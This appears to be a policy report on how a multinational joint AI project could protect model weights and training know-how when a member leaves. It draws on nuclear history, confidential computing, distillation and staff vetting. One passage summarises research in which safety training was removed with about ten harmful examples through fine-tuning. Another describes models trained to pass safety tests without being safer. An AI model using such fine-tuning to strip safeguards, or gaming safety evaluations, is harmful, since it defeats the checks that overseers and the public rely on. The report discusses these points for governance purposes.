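Confidential computing is a more practical option. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area designed to keep the computer's operator from reading them. Before releasing the decryption key, the members can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running.

*Tessera* (2026) describes a way to lock model weights to specific chips, although it is designed for small devices rather than data centres. Each chip has a private key fused into it at the factory. The developer encrypts the weights with a separate 256-bit key, then encrypts that key for one chip and one approved program. The chip checks the program before loading the key, and the key never enters memory that other software can read. A member that copied the encrypted weights to another machine could not decrypt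 them.

A training cluster needs this protection across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its AI chips with the H100, and in January 2026 it announced a system that extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also increasingly emphasize hardware protection, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025).

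In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Confidential computing can be put in place with existing technology, but engineers have yet to design and build the hardware module.

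The protection is weakest against whoever controls the building. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could then forge part of the evidence that protected Nvidia systems rely on. A host government would have better equipment and much more time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years.

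Even if the chips had no flaws, the members would still depend on the company that makes them, because it controls the keys behind the attestations. In the example project, that company is in A. Confidential computing could therefore help A, D and E protect the model from B and C as hosts, but it would do much less to protect the model from A. The United States would have the same advantage in MacAskill's plan.

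A split key is more useful for backups, which no chip has to read until someone needs them. B and C could encrypt the hourly copies they store so that any three of the five members could unlock them together. If A left, the other four members could open the latest copy and continue training. B could not continue alone unless it took the weights from its own running chips.

### Deletion and imitation

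A treaty can require a departing member to delete its copy of the weights. The other members can watch it wipe a server, but they generally cannot prove that no other copy exists. Software might find forbidden copies on the machines that inspectors know about, but nobody can search every drive in a country.

At best, the project can limit where readable copies of the weights exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights in a few data centres whose security, including against insiders, other parties can check. The project could also slow the data centres' connections to the outside. At 100 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte model off-site would take 44 hours, which gives monitors time to notice. But a host government can always physically remove the drives.

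*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* discusses another safeguard, training the model to work properly only with a secret key. A leaked copy would then be of little use on its own. This could stop an ordinary thief, but a government with compute and skilled engineers could probably retrain the model to work without the key.

A member that never had the weights can still imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek finished its R1 model in January 2025, then trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them produced with R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

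Suppose E has 100,000 officials, doctors and researchers who each ask the project's model ten questions a day. E would collect a million answers a day, which it could use to train a copy of the model. It would need to select good answers, and the copy would be weaker on subjects its users had rarely asked about. The project could hide the model's reasoning and watch for unusual requests, but it could hardly limit the number of questions enough to prevent distillation without making the model useless to E's citizens. Hardware protection would not prevent distillation either, because E needs only the answers it is entitled to receive.

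### How quickly an old model loses value

A departing member's copy of the weights quickly loses its commercial value. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. If E left with a model as good as the best on the market, its competitors could expect to download something similar about three months later. The gap may be larger for particular skills.

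Prices have also fallen quickly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19 a year. If that rate still held, a competitor could offer for about €53,000 what had cost €1 million a year earlier. E could improve its copy with further training, but it would have to pay for the compute and would no longer receive the project's updates.

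Some dangerous uses depend on a model's absolute ability, so the risk doesn't fade in the same way. If a model can guide someone through making a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere doesn't make those instructions less useful. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages and pick out critics may not need the latest model either. Cyberattacks are a mixed case, since defenders with newer models can repair the weaknesses an old one finds, but many hospitals and factories use equipment that nobody updates. The project should therefore decide who may hold a readable copy by testing what the model can do, rather than assuming an old model is safe.

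### Publishing the weights

If the project publishes its weights, a departing member takes nothing that others cannot get, and no member can lose access to the published model because another leaves or shuts down a server. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) bases this argument on the American restrictions of June 2026 and concludes that open-source AI should be a strategic priority for Europe.

Some public projects have chosen to release their models openly. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that a European consortium led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open-source frontier model covering all 24 official EU languages. If a partner withdrew after the model was published, the remaining partners and all users could keep running it. The remaining partners would still have to replace the lost money and expertise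 to train the next model.

Publishing the weights also gives members less reason to stay. A government that can download the model for free may ask why it should pay €1 billion a year to help make it, and the other members can no longer threaten to withhold it. Publishing after a delay would avoid much of this problem, because members would keep early access to each new version. Non-members would still benefit, but they would have no say in what the project built next.

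The security case against publishing model weights is that nobody can withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads does not address the underlying weakness and may push users towards unsupervised suppliers.

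Gomes would rather combine open weights with chips that can prove what they are running. This would not cover the many existing chips without this feature, and smaller models already run on ordinary computers. Closed access also keeps an advantage despite the experiment, because a company can close a customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning but cannot withdraw a published model from everyone who has downloaded it.

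For the example project, a reasonable rule would be to publish a version once open models of similar ability are available, which would take about three months at the recent pace. Publication would then add little danger and protect every member from losing that version. If testers found that a model could give serious help with biological weapons, the project should keep it closed however old it was, and accept that a departing host might still have a copy.

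## Why know-how cannot be recalled

A member that leaves without a copy of the weights still has researchers who remember how the project trained the model. The best evidence of how much such knowledge helps a former partner comes from three nuclear partnerships that broke down after one side had taught the other a great deal.

| Former partner | What it already had | What it had to do without | First test |
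|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (the United States ended sharing in 1946) | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb, reactor research from a joint laboratory in Montreal, a share of the uranium ore | American records, measurements and factory experience | 3 October 1952 |
| China (the Soviet Union ended its help in 1959–60) | Thousands of trained engineers, a reactor, design data for a uranium enrichment plant | A promised prototype bomb, and Soviet advisers to help finish the plants | 16 October 1964 |
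| India (Canada suspended cooperation after the 1974 test) | A Canadian reactor, American heavy water, scientists with training from abroad | Foreign help with later reactors | 18 May 1974 |

### Britain after 1946

Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb projects in August 1943, and more than twenty British scientists went to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred even allies from receiving restricted nuclear data. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

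In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own atomic bomb, and its scientists set out to copy the one dropped on Nagasaki. Those who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a working manual from memory. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), they could list the components and explain the principle but often did not know how to make the parts. None knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, for example. They had also left detailed experimental results behind and had to repeat the experiments. In 1944, British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for atomic research of all kinds. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

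Britain tested its bomb five years and nine months after deciding to build it, while the Americans had taken about three years to build the first one. If full American help would have let Britain match that pace, the cut-off delayed Britain by at most two years and nine months. Some of that gap arose because Britain had less money and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. One to two years seems a fair estimate of the delay caused by the cut-off.

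American bomb records alone would probably have saved less time than that, because Britain also had to produce plutonium. Its two production reactors started in October 1950 and June 1951 and produced less than planned, so Britain did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the summer of 1952.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first atomic test, so Britain was still years behind. But Britain tested its own hydrogen bombs in 1957, and the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958. An excluded partner that rebuilds the technology can therefore become worth readmitting.

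### China after 1960

According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union agreed in 1955 to help China with nuclear physics and the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and it let Chinese scientists study in the USSR. In 1957 it also promised China a prototype atomic bomb. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew that promise in June 1959, and by August 1960 all the Soviet specialists on the weapons programme had gone home.

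The Soviet advisers had given much more help with plants and training than with the bomb itself. MacKenzie reports that the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When two of these designers left, the Chinese recovered useful information from documents the designers had shredded badly. China also had expertise from elsewhere. Qian Sanqiang, a leading physicist in the programme, had spent more than a decade studying in France.

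The loss of Soviet help narrowed China's options. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that in April 1960 China chose to concentrate on enriched uranium, mainly because work on its plutonium plant was slow. China's first bomb therefore used uranium, unlike the first Soviet, British and French bombs.

China would still have needed time to build a bomb if the Soviet Union had delivered the prototype. Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American design in 1945 and still took four years to build a copy, partly because they had to create an industry to supply the materials. If China had needed four years from June 1959, it would have tested in mid-1963, a little over a year earlier than it did. Soviet engineers could have saved China more time by staying to finish the plants, so the break probably delayed China's first test by one to two years.

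Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union helped China. Many have pointed to Khrushchev's belief in world revolution and the strength of the alliance. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia use newer Chinese sources to argue that in 1954 Khrushchev mainly wanted Mao's support in a power struggle at home. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 then alarmed him, but Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid still laid the foundation for China's programme. If they are right, a short-lived political need led to a permanent transfer of know-how.

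China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken about seven years between the two. By then China was training its own specialists, and the Soviet Union had no assistance left to withdraw.

### India after 1974

India's partners acted too late to affect its first nuclear test, in 1974. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Mumbai. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. CIRUS started up in July 1960 without international inspections, and India used plutonium from it in the 1974 test.

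Indian engineers built the plant that separated the plutonium from the used fuel, and neither Canada nor the United States provided a bomb design. MacKenzie dates the start of the weapons work to about 1964, so it took roughly ten years. He mentions reports that the Soviet Union may have helped, but finds it impossible to be sure.

India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada rejected that interpretation and suspended nuclear cooperation, which may have slowed India's later projects. India spent about ten years building its next large research reactor, Dhruva, and needed almost three more to bring it to full power. CIRUS had taken about five years with Canadian help. Dhruva was larger and had technical faults, so the loss of foreign help explains only part of the difference.

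Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied to India or the know-how it had taught the operators, and India kept running the reactor until 2010. A partner that supplies a plant and trains its operators can therefore lose control of the plant and the know-how at once. An AI project would be in the same position if it built a data centre in a member country and taught that country's engineers to train models there.

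### Knowledge that people lose

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw a more hopeful lesson from the history of nuclear weapons. They argue that much of what designers know is tacit, and that people lose such skills when they stop practising. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, a government that wanted them again would have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the documents.

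The early designers underestimated the practical work. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* cites Edward Teller's recollection that a fellow physicist advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. Teller later helped found Livermore, a second American laboratory, whose cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, and its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's failures are imperfect evidence, since the laboratory had deliberately tried new designs.

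MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Some remembered a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. During the pause, designers came to trust their computer calculations more, especially as experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed, the results showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

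But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a second builder has several advantages. It knows that the task is possible and which approaches have worked, and it can find related skills in civilian industry. The Soviet Union, for example, could concentrate on plutonium at first because the Americans had shown that a plutonium bomb worked.

Researchers also forget their skills far too slowly for forgetting to protect an AI project. A departing member with its own compute can put its researchers back to work within weeks, so they may never lose their skills. If the member has no compute, its researchers have little opportunity to practise and may take jobs elsewhere.

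A member whose staff only watched the work would leave with less know-how than one whose staff did it. Suppose member E's researchers attended meetings and read reports, while member B's engineers ran the training. E's staff would know which methods worked and could avoid some expensive mistakes. But they might still struggle to tell whether a sudden drop in a model's performance came from bad data, a faulty chip or an error in the code, problems that B's engineers would have handled many times. B would therefore take home nearly all of the project's lead, and E only part of it.

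### What better methods are worth

Better training methods produce the same model with less compute, so a member that leaves with them can do more with its chips. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image-recognition program to match the best result of 2012 took 44 times fewer calculations in 2019. Over the same period, the usual rate of hardware progress would have made calculations about 11 times cheaper. Multiplied together, these gains would have cut the total cost by a factor of about 480.

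Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a broader estimate for language models. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models. They then related the score to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, developers could therefore reach the same score with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

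At that rate, methods that are 18 months ahead are equivalent to 6^1.5, or about 15, times the compute. The estimate is very uncertain, because yearly gains in the three model families ranged from 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also found a central estimate of nine times a year when they tracked the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of about three times a year.

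| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 4-month lead | Value of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times the compute | 5 times the compute |
| 6 times | 1.8 times the compute | 15 times the compute |
| 9 times | 2.1 times the compute | 27 times the compute |

A joint project's lead may more realistically be about four months. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models scored within about 0.2 points of each other, while the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year. This puts the leading developers roughly four months apart, although the gap reflects differences in compute as well as methods. If a joint project were no further ahead than that, the know-how a departing member took with it would be worth less than a doubling of that member's compute. It could be worth a 15-fold increase only if the project were far ahead of all outside developers.

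A member that understood only part of the work also gains less from the lead. If E's staff could reproduce six months of an 18-month lead, those six months would multiply E's compute by about 2.4.

### How the advantage fades

Even a large multiplier gives a departing member little if that member has few chips. Suppose the example project has 100 units of compute and methods 18 months ahead of the published ones. B leaves and keeps the 30 units on its territory. E also leaves, with one unit in its universities. For simplicity, assume E has the same knowledge as B. A rival outside the project has 30 units and uses published methods.

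Published methods improve sixfold a year. B can test new ideas on its own chips, so we assume it makes half as much progress as the outside world. E has too little compute to make its own progress, and switches to published methods once they catch up with its own. The table shows how much compute the rival would need to match each departing member.

| Time since departure | B's lead in methods | Compute needed to match B | E's lead in methods | Compute needed to match E |
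|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 441 units | 18 months | 15 units |
| 6 months | 15 months | 282 units | 12 months | 6 units |
| 1 year | 12 months | 180 units | 6 months | 2.4 units |
| 18 months | 9 months | 115 units | None | 1 unit |
| 2 years | 6 months | 73 units | None | 1 unit |
| 3 years | None | 30 units | None | 1 unit |

When it leaves, E has the world's best methods but is worth only half as much as a rival with ordinary ones. B is far ahead of the same rival and stays ahead for almost three years. The assumed rates are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly training methods spread between developers. If outsiders hired B's engineers or worked out the methods from published results, B's lead would disappear sooner.

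B would also fall behind the project it had left. If A, C and D kept the other 70 units and stayed 18 months ahead of published methods, B would start with 43 percent of their compute and equally good methods. A year later, its methods would be six months behind theirs, and its chips could do only 17 percent as much as theirs. The remaining members therefore face the greatest risk in the first months, when B could begin a large training run with methods that nobody outside the original project has.

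*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI may automate much of the research on training methods relatively early, which would speed up progress. If published methods improved 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, they would catch up with a 15-fold advantage in nine months instead of 18. Automation would also help a departing member with plenty of compute, which could use AI to replace some of the researchers it had lost.

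### Where the nuclear comparison fails

All three former partners needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years to produce. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists these materials first among the things a country needs for a nuclear weapon. Nothing an AI project needs is as hard to obtain. Chips come closest, but a leaver may already host thousands of them, and it can buy or rent more unless export controls prevent it. A leaver with a working data centre would therefore probably be delayed less than the one to two years seen in the British and Chinese cases, though one with no access to chips might be delayed longer.

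Code is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Engineers working from the same drawings can produce different parts, because materials vary and workers use their own judgement, whereas a copy of the project's training code is exact and will usually run on the same type of chip with little extra work. The code contains many small decisions of the kind that a British scientist in 1947 had to remember or rediscover. B could recover some tacit knowledge by rerunning old experiments, which takes hours or days for a small model. That option weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument when a leaver has both code and compute.

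But AI know-how loses its value faster than nuclear weapons know-how. A bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city, while a commercial developer using training methods from two years ago would be far behind. If the remaining members mainly want to stay ahead, they can accept a departing member keeping some methods as long as they keep finding better ones. Obsolescence does less to reduce the risk of serious harm, as is also true of copied weights.

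The remaining members can also limit a departing member's supply of new chips and stop sharing improvements on the day it gives notice. Limiting what each member learns would protect more, but the project has to start years before anyone leaves.

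## Dividing knowledge among members

Compartmentalization gives each person or member only the knowledge needed for their own task. In a joint AI project, the founders would decide early whose staff work on which parts of the model. A departing member would then leave with detailed know-how about its own parts and a general idea of the rest.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), preventing theft of training methods has probably had less attention than preventing theft of weights. The paper leaves open how burdensome such protection would be, including how much secure rooms slow government projects.

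### Which parts give away the recipe

Work on a model has seven parts. One is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

| Part | What a member learns by doing the work | Could a member supply or use it as a sealed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sources help, and in what proportions | Partly: an owner can train on its own collection without showing it to anyone |
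| Architecture (the model's internal layout) | The design, most of which anyone with the weights can also work out | No |
| Training code | Much of the recipe, including how to keep a large run stable | Only if the member submits jobs and never changes the code |
| Chips and infrastructure | How to build and run a large cluster | Yes: a host can supply power and machines without seeing the software |
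| Post-training | How to turn a raw model into a useful one | Partly: a member can supply exercises and expert answers |
| Evaluation | What the model can and cannot do | Yes, for tests that need only the model's answers |
| Deployment | How people use the model | Yes |

The training code, the data mix and the post-training methods make up most of the recipe. A member that knew only one of them would still have to work out the other two, though published research would help. Records of failed experiments can be as valuable as the code, because a competitor that has them can avoid the same mistakes.

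When a training run goes wrong, the cause may be in the data, the code or the chips, and an engineer who can inspect only one of these may never find it. The project would therefore need an integration team with full access, and each member with staff on that team could leave the project with an outline of the whole training recipe.

### What earlier projects hid

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, divided knowledge strictly. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The scientists at Los Alamos resisted, and their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings to discuss difficult problems. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a memo that sets out Oppenheimer's compromise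 between full exchange and Groves's rule.

Dividing knowledge within the Manhattan Project somewhat limited what Britain could do after it left. The Americans kept British scientists out of Hanford, where the project produced plutonium, and Britain had to develop its own production after 1946. But open discussions at Los Alamos let people there learn about the whole bomb, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team who passed the design to the Soviet Union.

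Secrecy also slowed the work. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes young army engineers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they improved the methods themselves and finished nine problems in three months. That is nine times the earlier rate, although some of the gain probably came from running several problems at once.

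Secrecy was dangerous at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, because the staff did not know that storing too much uranium together could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help fix it. An officer asked him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. According to a passage reprinted by the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without knowing the physics behind them. The managers then let him explain the physics to the staff.

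Uranium enrichment offers a working example of black-box supply, in which a customer runs a machine but may not look inside it. Urenco, a joint company of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 2005 the three countries signed a treaty with France that let the French company Areva buy half of Urenco's centrifuge manufacturer. The manufacturer supplied a new French plant, whose operator runs the centrifuges without access to their design.

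Black-box supply suits centrifuges because they can run for many years without anyone opening them. But the operator depends on the manufacturer to expand the plant or replace machines. The arrangement also does not prevent leaks by the supplier's own staff and contractors. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the Urenco programme, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

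The United States withheld the F-35's source code from all its partners, including Britain, which had paid more towards development than any other foreign partner. Britain threatened to leave in 2006 and stayed after receiving assurances that it could operate its aircraft independently. Partners can update the files that help the aircraft recognise threats, but they rely on the United States and its contractors to change the core software. Withholding the code protected it when Turkey had to leave, but it also makes British plans depend on American schedules. Britain does not expect its Meteor and Spear 3 missiles to be ready on the aircraft until the early 2030s, partly because of delays to the F-35's upgrades.

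ITER's members chose the opposite rule. Under their 2006 agreement, a member that generates knowledge in the project must license it to the others, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. Knowledge that companies had before the project gets more protection, especially trade secrets. The sharing rule gives members a reason to stay, but it also means that Russia has kept its access to shared results since 2022, although several other members have imposed sanctions on it. ITER can accept this more easily than an AI project could, because commercial fusion power is still far off, whereas an AI developer can use a better training method the same week it learns of it.

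### Sealed software and tiered membership

In software, an interface can do the job of the sealed casing. If B's engineers want to test a new data collection, they could send the data and a few settings to the project's server and get back the trained model's scores without seeing the training code. This works well for finished tools but less well for the training code itself, because engineers change it constantly and have to read it to trace faults.

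The project could let outsiders read such code in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection and with phones left at the door. Visitors could remember what they read but could not leave with an exact copy, which would put them in much the same position as the British scientists who wrote their bomb manual from memory.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan written for the Centre for Future Generations, divides both the work and the members into tiers. Permanent teams at a central site would usually do the most sensitive work, with very little outside help. Universities and companies across Europe would share the rest. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud.

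These tiers limit the damage mainly when a partial member leaves. Losing a full member would hurt the project most, because full members pay the most and know the most, and the tiers offer the least protection against it. The plan would let the project expel a misbehaving member or restrict its access, but by then the member would already have learned a good deal.

The boundary between the tiers could also move. Petropoulos and colleagues want security to tighten as models become more capable, so a partial member might join for research that the project later closes to it. Losing that access may give the member a reason to leave, so the founders should agree in advance on what they would offer it instead.

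Connecting the compartments also costs money. The plan includes "systems engineers", who would follow all the research programmes and help them work together. According to the plan, DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent 7 to 9 percent of its research budget on such staff in 2017. The same share of the example project's budget would be €700–900 million a year, roughly what E contributes.

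### Federated training

Project Tapestry uses a version of federated training for a small number of large sites, which keep their data and exchange only changes to the model's weights. Each site trains the entire model for hundreds or thousands of steps before sending its changes to a coordinator (AI Alliance, 2026). Researchers showed in 2019 how to reconstruct training examples from the changes made in a single step. Sending changes only after many steps leaves less trace of each example and lets the sites use ordinary internet connections.

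Tapestry's first tests, two experiments in training and tuning shared models, used four sites: BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. Besides the harm from merging less often, the AI Alliance found that unequal hardware limited what the sites learned from each other. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of the other site's updates. In the example project, A could likewise finish before C and merge few of C's updates unless the project matched each site's workload to its speed.

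In tests, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A government that joined and contributed data to get a model suited to its own society might therefore be disappointed, at least with the methods tested so far.

Exchanging weights protects the data but not the model, because every site has a full copy of the shared base. This is deliberate in Tapestry, and the AI Alliance lists a right to exit among the things countries need from AI infrastructure. A project that wanted to stop a departing member from using its model would have to divide the training differently.

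Training materials from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) compare the main ways to split training across chips. In data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and works on different data. In pipeline parallelism, each chip has only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system that uses pipeline parallelism so that participants no longer need to fit a whole model on their own machines.

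Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early training run with this system. The run divided a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages, on chips spread around the world, and reached about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data centre. At that speed, a run that takes 100 days in one data centre would take about 154. A participant that held one stage would leave with about a sixteenth of the model, but the run would stop if nobody else had a copy of that stage.

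The project could avoid this by keeping two copies of each part. A, B and C could divide the model's layers into three groups and give each group to two of them. Any two hosts would then have the whole model, so the project could continue if one left. But the member that left would have two thirds of the model, which might save it much of the work of training a new one. If B had the first and last groups, it would also see all the middle group's inputs and outputs, and could record them to train a replacement for that group.

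Another design is to train a separate module on each member's data and join the modules afterwards. The project could then remove a departing member's module without retraining the others, but each member would still need a copy of the common base to train its module.

### Errors that nobody can see

Compartments can hide faults that would be obvious to someone with a wider view. Suppose E's data team accidentally includes questions from a safety test in the training data. The model scores well, and evaluators in B, who cannot see the data, report that it is safe. Post-training can cause a similar problem if engineers teach the model to avoid the particular answers a test looks for without making it safer in other situations.

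One reply is that evaluators can have wide access even if builders do not. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes separate audit and risk-monitoring teams for a project run by the US government. Technical staff would report to these teams at regular intervals, after each set increase in the scale of training, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run paused immediately, but a longer pause would need more senior approval.

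Warnings can cross compartments quickly without carrying much secret detail. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project could use a similar channel to alert all members at once, so that the government hosting a dangerous model could not keep the news to itself.

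The Oak Ridge example supports giving evaluators wide access, because a visitor with broader knowledge found the danger there. But the staff still had to learn some of the physics to work safely, so evaluators also need the power to share what they know. Builders need a way to report problems directly to the evaluators, because builders will often notice them first.

If evaluators had wide access, every member would have a few people who had seen the whole project. They would know which methods worked, though they would have less practical skill than the engineers who used them. The project could reduce this risk by letting evaluators inspect everything but keep no code, and by having them work on project computers.

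Members may also object to paying for research that they cannot learn from. Suppose B gains €5 billion by staying, would forfeit €1 billion by leaving, and could gain €4 billion elsewhere with the know-how it took with it. Leaving would cost it €2 billion overall. Compartments might cut its gain from staying to €3 billion, because its engineers learn less, and its gain elsewhere to €2.5 billion, because it has less to offer a rival. Leaving would then cost B only €1.5 billion. Compartments give a member more reason to stay only if they reduce the value of leaving more than they reduce the value of staying. Early access to models or extra computing time could offset the lost value of staying.

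### What B would take with it

The example project also has to keep working after a departure. If only A's staff understood the training code, the other members could not train a new model without A. Each part of the project therefore needs staff from at least two members.

| Part | Members whose staff do the work |
|---|---|
| Data mix | C and E |
| Architecture and training code | A and D |
| Chips and infrastructure | A, B and C |
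| Post-training | B and E |
| Evaluation and deployment | All five |

E learns two parts of the recipe because it has no data centre to use them in. If any one member leaves, at least one remaining member still understands each part, but if A and D both left, no remaining member would know how to maintain the training code.

If B left, it would take the post-training methods, the test results and its experience of running a large cluster. It might also have the model's weights from its own machines. B could then keep running the current model and improve it with further training, but it would have to work out the data mix and the training code before it could build a good successor. This assumes that the project sends the training code to B's sites encrypted and that the hardware protection works, which would be hard to guarantee against a host government.

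In the earlier estimate of what know-how is worth, B had 30 units of compute and an 18-month lead over published methods, which made it equal to a rival with 441 units. If dividing the knowledge left B with six months of that lead, it would equal a rival with 73 units, and its advantage would disappear after one year instead of three. If the project's whole lead were only four months, dividing the knowledge would have a much smaller effect, and B would equal a rival with 37 units instead of about 55.

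Dividing knowledge into compartments would slow the project's research every year, even if no member left. If it slowed research by a tenth, the project would lose 1.2 months a year compared with an undivided project. At that rate, a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years, and an 18-month lead in 15. Strict compartments therefore make sense for a project that is far ahead. A project that is only slightly ahead would do better to restrict only the training code and the data mix, and let its researchers discuss everything else freely.

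## Staff loyalty and vetting when a member turns adversarial

Compartments limit what each person in a joint AI project learns, but some staff still need wide access. If relations between B and the other members suddenly broke down, B's citizens on the staff would still have their passes, accounts and knowledge. Most would be as loyal to the project as before. But B's government could recall the staff it had lent, and could ask others for help or threaten their relatives. The remaining members would struggle to tell who had agreed to help.

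Suppose the example project has 1,500 staff, including 300 citizens of B. The project employs 200 of them directly, and the other 100 are on loan from B's ministries and laboratories. B's citizens know the post-training methods and help run the clusters. The project would lose a fifth of its staff if it shut out all 300, but if it shut out none of them, B may keep learning from the project throughout the dispute.

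### Whom the staff answer to

International organisations have a standard rule on loyalty. Article 100 of the United Nations (UN) Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The convention that founded the physics laboratory CERN has a similar rule. Under such a rule, a citizen of B on the project's staff would take no orders from B and would not lose their job because of B's behaviour.

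A government grants national security clearances to people it trusts with its own secrets, expects them to report foreign contacts, and can withdraw a clearance with little explanation. In a joint project, colleagues from other member countries are foreign contacts. If a job requires a national clearance, the government that grants it can in effect dismiss someone who is supposed to be independent of it by withdrawing the clearance.

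The UN faced this conflict in the early 1950s. Its first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, dismissed American staff who had refused to answer US investigators' questions about communist links, and in January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans working for the UN. The UN's tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of the dismissed staff, and in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had to pay it. The United States remained a member throughout, as well as the UN's host and largest funder, so a project can come under this kind of pressure without any member leaving.

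Staff on loan are in a weaker position. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN in New York, asked for asylum in the United States in 1983. His supervisors wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire. The tribunal upheld that decision, partly because extending a loan needed the Soviet government's consent, and the International Court of Justice left the ruling in place in 1987. The 100 people on loan from B would have the same problem, so their contracts should let them apply for a direct post without B's approval.

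NATO members use mutual recognition for alliance secrets, which means each government clears its own citizens and the others accept the result. This is quick and avoids having foreign investigators question a member's citizens, but it exposes every member to the vetting mistakes of the least careful one.

### Two clearances that failed

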